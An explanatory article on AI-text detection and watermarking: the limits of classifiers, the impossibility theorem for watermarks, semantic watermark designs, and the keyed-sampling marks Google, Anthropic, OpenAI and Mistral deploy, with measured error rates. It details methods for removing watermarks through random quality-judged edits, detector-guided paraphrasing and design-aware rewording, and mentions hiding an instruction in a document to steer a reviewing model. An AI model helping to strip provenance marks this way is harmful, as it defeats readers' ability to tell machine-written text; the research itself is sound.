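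The inequality is correct, but it only matters if TV is small. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated TV on artificial data and text from GPT-2, and found that the estimates fell as models grew larger, though they say measuring it for real language is extremely hard. They also point out that a watermark can make TV large again. The provider makes the model's choices differ from a person's in a way that can be detected only with the key, so the bound for watermarked text can be close to 1.

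Krishna and colleagues objected that the argument doesn't apply to their store either, because detection with the store doesn't depend on whether a text looks human. The inequality does hold for every detector, but the store records exactly what the model wrote, and a person is very unlikely to write one of those texts by chance. The bound therefore matters mainly for classifiers, which have neither a key nor a record.

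Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that even classifiers can succeed if they see more text. With a TV of 0.1, the best possible AUROC for one sample is about 0.6. With more samples from the same source, small differences accumulate and this bound approaches 1 exponentially fast. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², as in the table for watermarks. In one experiment, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. Paraphrasing reduced performance by about 15%, but performance still improved with longer texts.

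The main theorem of Chakraborty and colleagues assumes that the samples are independent. That may be roughly true in their own example, where an investigator collects hundreds of posts from an account that could be a bot. It is less plausible for one student's essays, which share a style. They extend the theorem to dependent samples and show that detection then requires more of them, but their model describes related sentences within a text, not a person whose writing differs from the human average.

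The theorem also describes the best possible detector, which would use the probability of each text under both human and machine writing. Nobody knows those probabilities for human writing as a whole. So the reply shows that a small TV doesn't make detection impossible, but it doesn't provide a detector that works when TV is small.

### The impossibility theorem for watermarks

The bound on classifiers largely does not apply to watermarks, but in *Watermarks in the Sand* (November 2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved a limit that applies to them directly. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without seriously reducing the quality of the text. Under two assumptions, they proved that strong watermarks cannot exist.

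The first assumption is that the attacker can tell whether an altered text is at least as good a response to the prompt as the original. The second is that the attacker can make small random edits that preserve quality reasonably often, and that enough of these edits can turn any good response into practically any other.

The attacker makes a random edit, such as replacing a few neighbouring words, and keeps it only if the judge detects no loss of quality. They repeat this until the text no longer depends on the starting text. Since the key influenced only the starting text, the final text is unrelated to the key, and the detector will flag it no more often than it flags unmarked writing. The attacker doesn't need access to the detector or have to know which watermark the provider uses.

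The text an attack produces has to be as good as the original, but it doesn't have to mean the same thing. For example, someone who wants an essay may accept any essay that would get the same grade.

Both assumptions are necessary. Without a reliable judge, errors accumulate, and the attacker removes the watermark by ruining the text. If the edits can't move the text far enough from the original, it may keep much of its watermark. In the extreme case, a prompt has only one good response, such as the solution to a set of equations in a prescribed format. No edit can then preserve its quality, but the provider can't watermark the response either, because a watermark requires a choice between good responses.

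Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that the attack should be possible wherever watermarking is. This is the weakest step in their argument, because watermarking requires only that many good responses exist, while the attack also requires a path of small edits between them. A model can generate a story with a different plot from the start, but turning one story into another a few words at a time may require passing through versions that make no sense.

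The theorem also doesn't rule out weaker watermarks. A provider may be satisfied with one that survives copying and light editing and makes evasion harder. An attacker who has an unmarked model of equal quality doesn't need the attack, because that model could write a new response.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on three watermarks in text from Llama 2. The average z for the green-list watermark fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and the averages for the other two fell below 1.5. For the texts that lost their watermark, GPT-4's comparisons with the originals averaged between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, only a slight preference for the originals.

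### Later tests

In *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues tested both assumptions with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and found that neither held well in practice.

To test whether edited texts lose their connection to the original, the researchers took two responses to the same prompt, edited one up to 1,000 times, and asked a language model which of the two the result came from. Llama 3.1 was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models identified the original in the rest. The random edits had therefore not changed the texts as much as the theorem requires. But an attacker doesn't need to make the original unidentifiable, because a story can keep its plot, and so remain traceable, after the watermark in its wording has gone.

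The language models used as judges were tested against human opinions on 795 edited texts. The best model scored 77% on F1, a measure that combines how many of its verdicts were right with how many cases it found. A judge that errs this often will let damage accumulate over hundreds of edits.

Averaged over three watermarks and seven ways of editing, the attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time. After human reviewers had rejected the texts that had become worse, the success rate was about 10%. An attacker would choose the best method instead of an average one, and the most successful combinations did considerably better:

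| Watermark | Most successful edits | Watermark removed | Removed with quality kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list | Groups of six tokens | 32% | 23% |
| SIR, which chooses its lists by the meaning of the preceding text | Whole sentences | 75% | 49% |
| Adaptive, which marks only places where the model has many choices | Whole document | 45% | 18% |

The figures in the last column are rough, because the reviewers were ten volunteers who read at most 20 texts for each combination. They still suggest that random editing was far from certain to remove a watermark in 2025. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn that better judges could make the attack work, and language models have probably become better at judging text since then. Their result also covers only one method of attack, so it doesn't show that the same watermarks would survive a good paraphraser whose output a person checks.

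Other attackers no longer rely on random changes. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) reports that paraphrasing guided by one detector's score reduced detection by every detector tested, including watermark detectors, and did so more than simple or repeated paraphrasing. Similarly, changes computed to fool an imitation of Shazam's method had also fooled Content ID.

Recent research treats both sides of the 2023 dispute as partly right. *SEMTRACE* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence as showing that rewriting can greatly weaken detectors, but that some of a watermark survives moderate rewriting if the text is long enough. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a test on unaltered output gives only an upper limit on how well a watermark will work in use, since people summarise, translate and combine texts even when they aren't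 trying to evade detection. Because the green-list watermark depends on particular pairs of tokens, some designers have tried to tie the watermark to the meaning of whole sentences instead.

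## Semantic watermarks: hashing the meaning of sentences

A semantic watermark ties the provider's signal to a sentence's meaning, in the hope that the signal will survive paraphrasing. The best-known design, *SemStamp* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), uses the same kind of hashing as image matching. It applies locality-sensitive hashing, a family of methods that give similar inputs similar codes, to the sentences a language model writes.

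### How SemStamp marks a sentence

A sentence encoder turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings should have vectors that point in nearly the same direction. SemStamp uses three random planes to divide the 768-dimensional space of these vectors into eight regions. As in NeuralHash, which has 96 planes, each plane supplies one bit that records which side of it the vector is on, so each region has its own three-bit code.

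The program uses the previous sentence's code and a secret number to seed a random choice of two allowed regions out of the eight. Suppose the previous sentence has the code 101 and the allowed codes are 001 and 110. The model generates "Members voted to close the library", which has the code 011, so the program discards it. The model then generates "Members argued about the library for two hours", which has the code 110, so the program keeps it. That code and the secret number determine the allowed regions for the next sentence. If no sentence lands in an allowed region within a set number of attempts, the program keeps the last one.

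To check a text, the provider computes the code of every sentence and counts how many codes fall in a region that the preceding sentence allows. It then computes the same z-score as for green lists, with sentences in place of tokens and a quarter as the expected share.

A three-bit code would be useless for finding a listed photograph, because it would match one unrelated picture in eight. SemStamp can use such a short code because it doesn't match text against a list and combines weak evidence from many sentences. But a text has far fewer sentences than tokens. A 200-token passage may contain only ten sentences, and even if all of them pass, the z-score is 5.5.

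### The safety margin and rejected sentences

If a sentence's vector lies close to a plane, even a slight rewording may move it across. SemStamp therefore also rejects any candidate whose vector has a cosine between −0.02 and 0.02 with a vector perpendicular to any of the three planes. This excludes only vectors within about one degree of a plane.

In 768 dimensions, though, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to any given arrow. The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036, so each strip contains about 42% of all directions. If sentences pointed in random directions, the cost would be

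share that avoids all three strips ≈ 0.58³ ≈ 0.19

candidates per accepted sentence ≈ 4 / 0.19 ≈ 21

The 4 comes from allowing only a quarter of the regions. Real sentence embeddings don't point in random directions, but the measured overhead is similar. Hou and colleagues report an average of 13.8 candidates per accepted sentence and, elsewhere, a slowdown by a factor of 20.9. Without the margin, the average was 5.26 candidates.

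A provider can generate the candidates in parallel, which saves time but not computing power. Using more than ten times as much computing power for every answer would probably be unacceptable for a large chatbot.

In return, the text reads almost like unmarked text, because the program chooses among whole sentences and never pushes the model towards particular words. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to another language model. SemStamp's output scored 10.20, compared with 10.02 for unmarked text and 12.17 for text with a green-list watermark.

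### How much rewording the code survives

A random plane separates two arrows with a probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. Suppose that a paraphrase turns a sentence's vector by 20°. Then

one plane still gives the same bit: 1 − 20/180 ≈ 0.89

all three planes do: 0.89³ ≈ 0.70

the previous sentence also keeps its code: 0.70² ≈ 0.49

The previous sentence matters because its code decides which regions are allowed. In the other 51% of cases, the sentence still has about a one-in-four chance of landing in an allowed region. About 62% of the sentences therefore pass (0.49 + 0.51 × 0.25), or about 12.4 out of 20. Unmarked text would average 5, with a standard deviation of 1.94, so z is about 3.8.

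| Turn of each vector | Sentence keeps its code | Previous sentence does too | Sentences that pass, out of 20 | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20 | 7.7 |
| 10° | 0.84 | 0.71 | 15.6 | 5.5 |
| 20° | 0.70 | 0.49 | 12.4 | 3.8 |
| 40° | 0.47 | 0.22 | 8.3 | 1.7 |

If human sentences passed independently, a provider that wanted at most 1% false positives would have to require at least 11 of 20 sentences to pass. It would then detect about 81% of texts after a turn of 20°, but only 16% after a turn of 40°.

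These figures assume that every sentence passed before the paraphrase, that the paraphraser kept the sentences separate and in order, and that it turned each vector by the same angle. They also assume that the planes act independently, and that whether a sentence keeps its code doesn't depend on whether the previous one did. A paraphraser that rewords one sentence heavily probably does the same to its neighbours, so real results would vary more from text to text. The calculation ignores the safety margin, which should help the watermark survive, but it slightly overstates the watermark's survival in one case. When a sentence leaves its region and the allowed regions stay the same, only one of the other seven regions is allowed, so the sentence has a one in seven chance of passing. Correcting for this lowers 12.4 to about 12.

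The example is close to what Hou and colleagues measured. With three planes and no margin, 72.0% of paraphrased sentences kept their code, which corresponds to turning the sentence's vector by about 19°. With 16 planes, 33.5% kept their code. If every paraphrase turned the vector by 19°, only 17% would have kept a 16-bit code, so paraphrases must differ a good deal in how far they turn it.

By the same formula, a long code tolerates much less change. With 96 random planes, a 20° turn would leave every bit unchanged only about once in 80,000 times. NeuralHash could work with 96 bits only because its network gave copies of a picture almost identical vectors.

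### Clusters instead of planes

A random plane may cut through a group of sentences with similar meanings, so that a slight rewording moves a sentence into another region. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the planes with clusters in *k-SemStamp*. They encoded the sentences from 8,000 paragraphs similar to what the model would write, then used k-means to group the vectors into eight clusters. A new sentence belongs to the region of the nearest cluster centre. Fewer sentences then lie close to a boundary. The margin requirement rejected about 42% of sentences, compared with 81% for SemStamp, and the average number of candidates fell from 20.9 to 13.3.

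The table shows detection rates at a false positive rate of 1% for news passages of about 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a small model. Pegasus and Parrot are programs that paraphrase one sentence at a time.

| Paraphraser | Green list | SemStamp | k-SemStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 93.9% | 98.1% |
| Pegasus | 82.1% | 83.7% | 92.7% |
| Parrot | 31.5% | 56.2% | 78.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 33.9% | 55.5% |
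| GPT-3.5, fewest shared word pairs | 5.9% | 31.3% | 50.2% |

For the last row, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for ten versions of each sentence and chose one that shared few pairs of neighbouring words with the original. This weakens a green-list watermark, which depends on such pairs, much more than a semantic one.

The Pegasus results probably overstate the watermark's robustness, because the researchers trained the encoder on Pegasus paraphrases. In every row, the paraphraser also rewrote one sentence at a time, which largely preserved the number and order of sentences.

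k-SemStamp works best when the provider knows what kind of text the model will write. When Hou and colleagues used an encoder trained on news to mark book summaries, detection after Parrot fell from 86.3% to 65.5%. They call the loss minor, but a chatbot writes about everything, and no single set of eight clusters is likely to suit all of it.

### Split and merged sentences

When a paraphraser splits a sentence in two, either half may have a different code from the original. The second half also now determines which regions are allowed for the next sentence, so that sentence may no longer fall in one. The green-list watermark has the same problem with words instead of sentences, since one changed word could spoil two counts.

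In *AliMark*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each of 500 texts as a whole and found that it changed the number of sentences in most of them. The paraphrasing reduced SemStamp's detection rate on book summaries from 91% to 22%, at a false positive rate of 5%. Randomly deleting a fifth of the sentences, without rewording the rest, reduced it to about 50%.

Their own design, AliMark, does not depend on the previous sentence. The key is a long secret string of bits, and each sentence is meant to encode the next eight. The model writes 64 candidates for each sentence, and the program hashes them with eight secret planes and keeps the one whose code matches the most of those eight bits. If the hash bits behaved like coin tosses, the best candidate would match all eight only 22% of the time, but it would match at least seven 90% of the time.

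The detector lines up the codes in a text with the secret string and subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each missing or extra sentence. It also tries joining each pair of neighbouring sentences and cutting each sentence in half, and uses the best score it finds. This extra search also gives human texts more chances of a high score, so the provider has to account for it when setting the threshold.

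At a false positive rate of 1%, AliMark detected 93.8% of book summaries paraphrased by Pegasus, 95.2% by Parrot, 55.8% by DIPPER and 60.2% by GPT-3.5. For web text, the rates were 69.6%, 83.6%, 37.0% and 36.0%, in the same order. The design helps against paraphrasers that restructure a text, such as DIPPER and GPT-3.5, but it still misses about half of the texts they paraphrase.

### Marking words by their meaning

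Other designs apply the idea to tokens, which are far more numerous than sentences. *PASA* (Ai and He, 2026) sorts the model's vocabulary into four groups by meaning. At each step, the key and the groups of the preceding tokens seed a random choice of group, and the model usually picks its next token from that group. "Close" and "shut" would probably be in the same group, so replacing one with the other would spoil neither of the two counts that the same swap spoils in a green-list watermark.

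PASA chooses each group with the same probability the model gives it. Averaged over all possible keys, the model therefore writes exactly as it would without a watermark. The detector needs a smaller language model to estimate those probabilities.

In tests with Llama 2, PASA detected between 54% and 59% of texts that DIPPER had paraphrased, depending on how much DIPPER reordered the text, at a false positive rate of 1%. The detection rate for the green-list watermark fell from 47.5% with no reordering to 31.0% with the most. PASA worked well with three to about 100 groups. With more than 500, detection of altered text fell quickly, because a word and its replacement were more likely to be in different groups.

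Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, do without groups. Their Dual-Embedding Watermarking converts each likely next token and the few tokens before it into vectors, and scrambles both with secret random matrices. It then changes the token's score by

λ · tanh(γ√*n* · **p** · **c**)

**p** and **c** are the scrambled vectors of the token and its context, and *n* is their number of dimensions. λ sets the strength of the watermark, γ sets how quickly the change levels off, and tanh keeps it between −λ and λ. Words with similar meanings receive similar changes, even if they are in different languages. A small shift in meaning has only a small effect, whereas in SemStamp a sentence loses its mark as soon as it crosses one of the planes.

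After GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the texts, the detector found this watermark in 35.2% of them at the lower of two strengths and in 54.3% at the higher. At the higher strength, it also found the watermark in 52.1% of German translations and 29.9% of French ones. The researchers set the detection threshold for a 1% false positive rate on unmarked English text from the same model, and they warn that the true rate for paraphrased or translated text may be different.

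In the same tests, k-SemStamp detected 24.1% of the paraphrases and almost none of the German translations. It also took about 12 times as long to generate a text.

### One score for the whole text

Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026), in *SemField*, return to whole sentences but remove the regions. The key defines a single secret direction, **ω**, in the encoder's space. The score of a text with sentence vectors **x**₁ to **x**_T is

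score = **ω** · (**x**₁ + … + **x**_T) / |**x**₁ + … + **x**_T|

At each step, the model writes 64 candidates and the program keeps the one that raises this score the most. Reordering the sentences has no effect, because the sum stays the same. Splitting a sentence should do little harm, since the two halves together probably point in roughly the same direction as the whole.

The researchers compared SemField with 12 other watermarks. They paraphrased the texts with Pegasus, Parrot and DIPPER. They also used Qwen3.8-27B, a newer and stronger model, to rewrite each whole text while avoiding the original words. The table gives some of the detection rates for news text generated by OPT-1.3B, at a false positive rate of 1%.

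| Watermark | Unaltered | Pegasus | Parrot | DIPPER | Full rewrite by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.8% | 72.4% | 80.4% | 35.0% | 4.2% |
| SemStamp | 99.6% | 74.2% | 81.0% | 38.0% | 13.2% |
| k-SemStamp | 92.6% | 42.4% | 41.7% | 14.9% | 3.4% |
| AliMark | 99.4% | 87.6% | 93.4% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| SemField | 97.4% | 92.6% | 93.2% | 88.8% | 69.4% |

SemField did much better than the earlier designs against paraphrasers that rewrite the whole text. k-SemStamp did worse than SemStamp here, the reverse of what its designers found. One likely reason is that Gumma and colleagues used the same general-purpose encoder for all the semantic watermarks, while k-SemStamp's designers trained one for the type of text.

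Results from different papers are hard to compare. After Pegasus paraphrased text from OPT-1.3B, the green-list watermark was still detectable in 82.1% of passages in the SemStamp paper and 72.4% in the SemField paper, but in only 1.0% of web texts in the AliMark paper. Differences in settings, such as the number of preceding tokens that seed each list, may explain part of the gap. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable, but in those the designers tested their own watermark against other people's. Most experiments also used small models that continued a given passage, not chat models, whose text is often harder to watermark.

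### Attackers who know the design

An ordinary paraphraser moves a sentence out of its region only by accident. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum, 2026) tests an attacker who does it deliberately, knowing how semantic watermarks work but having neither the key nor access to the detector. The attack uses a public paraphrasing model and favours rewordings whose vectors, computed with a public encoder, are far from the original's. It can also reorder, split and merge sentences.

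The provider's encoder is secret, but this gives limited protection because a rewording that moves a sentence far in one encoder's embedding space tends to move it far in another's.

The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the text escaped detection and kept at least 90% of its content by their measure. At a 5% false positive rate, they succeeded with 32.6% to 47.9% of texts, depending on which of four semantic watermarks they attacked. A student who tried this on one essay would need a detector to tell whether it had worked.

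Diaa and colleagues then strengthened SemStamp and k-SemStamp to make SwordStamp and k-SwordStamp. These versions choose the candidate furthest inside an allowed region and keep the same allowed regions throughout the text. They also divide the text where the meaning changes instead of at punctuation, so splitting a sentence has less effect. The best attack without the key succeeded against k-SwordStamp 10.8% of the time. When the attacker had the detector and the key, the success rate rose to 39.7%, compared with 65.5% against k-SemStamp. The changes lowered k-SwordStamp's text quality score by 4.4 percentage points.

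This defence looks much weaker at a lower false positive rate. In the tests by Gumma and colleagues, k-SwordStamp detected, at a false positive rate of 5%, 83.7% of the texts that Qwen had rewritten, but only 49.6% at 1%.

Keeping the same regions throughout may also make the key easier to discover. Hou and colleagues point out that anyone who can query a detector could recover a fixed green list by submitting one word at a time. SemStamp makes such a search harder by changing the allowed regions from sentence to sentence. SwordStamp and SemField, which uses a single secret direction, lack this protection because they keep the regions fixed to withstand reordering.

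### The cost of tolerance

Suppose a watermarked article contains the sentence "The council voted to close the library", and someone inserts "not" before "to close". The sentence now means the opposite, but its vector will probably stay close to the original because it has nearly the same words and the same subject. Hou and colleagues trained SemStamp's encoder to place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to a randomly chosen sentence. A random sentence is hardly ever the first one's negation, so this training rarely penalizes the encoder for placing a sentence near its negation.

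The angle calculation does not depend on why a vector turned. If someone reversed the meaning of every sentence and each vector turned by 20°, about 12 sentences out of 20 would still pass, as many as after a faithful paraphrase that turned the vectors by the same angle. A green-list watermark also survives a single inserted word, but a semantic watermark is designed to survive changes to every sentence. A reader who took the watermark as proof that the provider's model made the claims in the text could therefore be badly wrong, even if nobody intended a forgery.

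A mark can also survive when most of the text comes from elsewhere. Gumma and colleagues added unrelated sentences to marked texts until they made up 80% of the total. SemField still flagged 37% to 53% of the texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

The method in *SEMTRACE* should detect a reversed claim. Zhang and colleagues hide an instruction in a document that leads a model to mention particular true facts when reviewing it. They then check the review for those facts with a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, so a review that denied a fact would not count as stating it. But this requires a list of facts prepared in advance for each document, which the provider of a general chatbot doesn't have.

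Image matching has a similar problem, since a loose threshold can accept a picture that someone has altered in a small but important way. A loose threshold also makes more unrelated pictures match, as PhotoDNA's did with celebrities' faces.

The secret key selects the allowed regions without regard to what a human writer has written. If a quarter of the regions are allowed, a human-written sentence therefore has on average a one-in-four chance of passing, whether the space has eight regions or 8,000. Larger regions let more rewordings of marked text pass without raising this average.

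They can, however, make false positives come in groups. An article about a single subject may have most of its sentences in the same region, and any one key either allows that region to follow itself or doesn't. If every sentence is in the same region, a human article has a one-in-four chance that all its sentences pass, which would give it the same z-score as perfectly marked text. Because the sentences aren't independent, the normal curve can't be trusted to give the false positive rate. Hou and colleagues set their thresholds from samples of human text instead.

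This may explain an odd result in the tests by Li and colleagues. k-SemStamp detected 91.1% of unaltered web texts at a false positive rate of 5%, but only 23.3% at 1%. A few human texts probably scored almost as high as the watermarked ones.

Similar human texts also tend to be flagged together. Gumma and colleagues prove that, over all possible keys, the correlation between two texts' SemField scores equals the cosine similarity of their summed vectors. Suppose two students answer the same question and this cosine similarity is 0.9. If a detector with a 1% false-positive rate wrongly flags one of them, it has about a 54% chance of also flagging the other. A new key would change which students are wrongly flagged, but the errors would still be correlated.

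Ai and He prove a limit on any watermark that survives every rewording with the same meaning. Whether its detector flags a text can depend only on the text's meaning. If the provider accepts a false positive rate of 1%, the detector may flag any given meaning under at most 1% of the possible keys. Suppose a question has only ten possible answers that differ in meaning. The chance that the detector flags even one of them under a random key is at most 10%. Under any other key, the detector flags none of the answers, so the detection rate can't exceed 10%. A short factual exam question comes close to this case, while a long story allows so many possible meanings that the limit hardly matters.

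## The watermarks that AI companies deployed in 2026

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral now watermark some or all of the text their chatbots write. They all use keyed sampling, which doesn't tie the watermark to meaning. A language model calculates how probable each possible next token is, then normally uses a random number to choose one. Keyed sampling replaces that number with one computed from a secret key and the last few tokens, which researchers call the window. The new numbers look just as random to anyone without the key.

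Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares watermarking to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players notice no difference, but someone who knows pi can recognise the game afterwards from its moves.

Companies probably chose keyed sampling because it takes less computation and shows no sign of harming the text. SemStamp discarded about a dozen sentences for each one it kept, whereas keyed sampling generates each token once. Google DeepMind gave watermarked answers to some users of the Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference in how often they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down compared with users who got unwatermarked answers.

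### Gumbel sampling

The companies' methods go back to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, a paper from Meta, explain how it works. The key and the window give every candidate token a number *R* between 0 and 1, and the program picks the token with the largest value of

*R*^(1/*p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose a sentence begins "After the vote the crowd was", and the model gives "quiet" a probability of 0.7 and "silent" 0.3. The key gives "quiet" the number 0.5 and "silent" 0.8. The results are 0.5^(1/0.7) ≈ 0.37 and 0.8^(1/0.3) ≈ 0.48, so the model writes "silent". Over all possible keys, "quiet" would win exactly 70% of the time. The green-list watermark lacks this property, because it makes green tokens more likely than the model intended.

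The detector computes *R* again for each token in the text and adds up the scores

score = −ln(1 − *R*)

"Silent" scores −ln(0.2), or 1.61. If the writer didn't have the key, the scores average 1, with a standard deviation of 1. In marked text, the winning tokens tend to have high numbers. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1/*n* scores on average

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

A token scores 1.5 on average if it was chosen from two equally likely words, and 2.9 if it was chosen from ten. If only one word was possible, the average is 1, the same as in unmarked text, because the key had no influence on the choice.

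If every token in a 200-token passage were an even choice between two words, the detector's total would average 300, seven standard deviations above the 200 expected by chance. If only one token in five offered such a choice and the rest were certain, the total would average 220, only 1.4 standard deviations above chance, and the detector would usually miss the watermark. Anthropic gives the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica* as an example of text with no room for a watermark, because only one word can correctly follow "Principia".

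With Gumbel sampling, the key and the window determine the next token. A chatbot that uses it therefore gives the same answer whenever someone repeats a question, which annoys users who ask again because the first answer was poor.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each word partly by chance. The program draws several candidate words at random from the model's probabilities and compares them in pairs, as in a tournament. For each round, the key and the window give every word a 0 or a 1. The word with the higher digit wins, and the program breaks ties at random.

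Suppose the four candidates are "quiet", "silent", "quiet" again and "angry". In the first round, "quiet" and "angry" have a 1 and "silent" has a 0, so "quiet" beats "silent", and "angry" ties with the other "quiet" and wins the coin toss. In the second round, the words get new digits. "Angry" has a 1 and "quiet" has a 0, so the model writes "angry". The detector later calculates that "angry" had a 1 in both rounds. The share of 1s is about half in unmarked text and higher in marked text.

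Each round adds only a little evidence. For example, a round might compare two candidates when the model gives two words equal probability. Half of the time both words have the same digit, and the winner's digit is then a 1 as often as a 0. When the digits differ, the word with the 1 wins three times in four, because it loses only if both candidates are the other word. Overall, 62.5% of winners have a 1, rather than 50%. Later rounds add less, because more of the surviving candidates are the same word.

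### What textGrain and Keyrings change

OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, lets the operator decide how much of the model's freedom in choosing words to give up. Entropy, the usual measure of this freedom, is one bit for an even choice between two words. Xiang Li, the textGrain paper's first author, gave a simplified example in an interview with 樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, in which a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so it averages 50% over all keys.

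A choice between 70% and 30% has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so the key has removed 0.12 of the 1 bit in an even choice. Gumbel sampling would have removed the whole bit. Sander and colleagues prove that a watermark that preserves the model's average probabilities can't provide more evidence per token than the entropy it removes. About 6.6 bits of evidence make a text 100 times as likely to be marked as unmarked. Gumbel sampling could provide that in seven even choices, while the weaker watermark in Li's example would need about 56.

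The full method, described in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026), works on groups of words. The key and the window divide the vocabulary into blocks and fill a table with numbers, with one row per block and several columns. The program selects one column and makes the blocks with high numbers in that column more likely. It sizes these changes so that they cancel out over all the columns and remove no more than a set share of the entropy. It then draws the token with fresh randomness.

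Mistral used another method to vary answers. According to Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, the Keyrings method uses Gumbel sampling but secretly picks one of several sets of keys for each request, so two people who ask the same question will often get different answers.

The detector has no record of which set the program picked, so it has to test for all of them. This gives unmarked text more chances of a high score, just as running several providers' detectors does. With 16 sets, the detector would have to test each at a false positive rate of about 0.006% to keep the total below 0.1%. Mistral's detector, TextOrca, partly makes up for such losses of sensitivity by giving more weight to the tokens that should carry more of the signal. It then calculates the probability that unmarked text would score as high. Where the calculation is inexact, it overestimates this probability, which makes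 it less likely to flag unmarked text.

### Why rewording breaks the mark

In all these methods, the function that turns a window into numbers behaves like a cryptographic hash. Changing one word of the window gives unrelated numbers, just as "hello" and "Hello" have unrelated SHA-256 codes. The detector can still work on edited text only because the text contains many windows and some of them are unchanged.

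As with the green-list watermark, replacing a word spoils its own count and the count of every token whose window contains it. With a three-token window, one replaced word therefore spoils four counts. With a window of *k* tokens, if someone replaces a random fraction *f* of the text, the share of counts that survive is

(1 − *f*)^(*k* + 1)

With a three-token window, replacing 10% of the tokens leaves 66% of the counts intact, and replacing 25% leaves 32%. Translating the text with another program leaves almost none of them intact, because it replaces every token.

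The mark is no more likely to survive if the replacement words are close synonyms. PASA puts "close" and "shut" in the same group, but a keyed function treats them like any two unrelated words. Li told 樊 that textGrain measures only the statistical relation between words and the key, not what the words mean.

Kuditipudi and colleagues showed in 2023 that keyed sampling does not need the window. Their program takes its random numbers from a fixed secret sequence, so replacing a word spoils only one count. The detector has to work out where in the sequence a passage began, which takes more computing. A window is more convenient for a provider that has to check short extracts from anywhere in a text. Shazam's fingerprint uses short stretches of sound for much the same reason.

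### Where the marks are in use

Google had built SynthID-Text into Gemini by 2024. The other three companies followed after the EU's requirement to mark AI output took effect in August 2026.

| Company | Watermark | On by default | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini | 2024 |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | All supported Claude models, worldwide | August 2026 |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU | October 2026 |
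| Mistral | Keyrings, presumably | Vibe, its chatbot app | December 2026 |

Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. It started with new models and has since extended the mark to older ones. The watermark also covers Claude when customers use it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that text from six older models may lack a reliable mark if a developer changes certain settings. One of these is temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely token, so the watermark key cannot affect the choice.

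OpenAI announced its watermark on 5 October and planned to introduce it in the EU over the following weeks. The watermark applies to "eligible" text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, but OpenAI has not said what makes text eligible (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default.

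Mistral began watermarking and published the Keyrings design on 2 December, the day the EU's transition period for existing systems ended. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* says that developers who use its models directly have to opt in. *Mistral adds invisible watermarking and signed C2PA metadata* (Williams, 2026) reports that Vibe also marks text from other companies' models that it hosts. *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Mistral doesn't mark source code, transcripts of recordings or text extracted from scanned pages.

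These differences limit what readers can conclude from a negative result. An AI-written essay may have no watermark even if nobody tried to evade detection, because it came from ChatGPT in the United States or from an app whose developer never turned the watermark on.

### OpenAI's error rates

OpenAI has published more about its watermark's failures than Anthropic, which gives no error rates in its two explanations. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations". At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words.

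OpenAI also replaced words in 400-token passages with synonyms. Replacing 10% of the words lowered detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 17%. Rijo writes that rewording or translating the text mostly removes the watermark.

The fall is about as steep as the formula for surviving counts suggests. If all passages started with the same strength of signal and the scores followed a normal curve, a detection rate of 92% would mean an average score 3.7 standard deviations above chance. Multiplying this by the share of surviving counts gives these predictions:

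| Words replaced | OpenAI's result | Predicted, two-token window | Predicted, three-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 10% | 66% | 65% | 55% |
| 25% | 17% | 23% | 13% |

The calculation is rough, since some passages start with a stronger signal than others and a word may consist of several tokens. But it suggests that other watermarks with windows of this length would lose their signal about as quickly as textGrain does. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its watermark completely. By OpenAI's figures, that would be true if an editor changed one word in ten, but not one in four.

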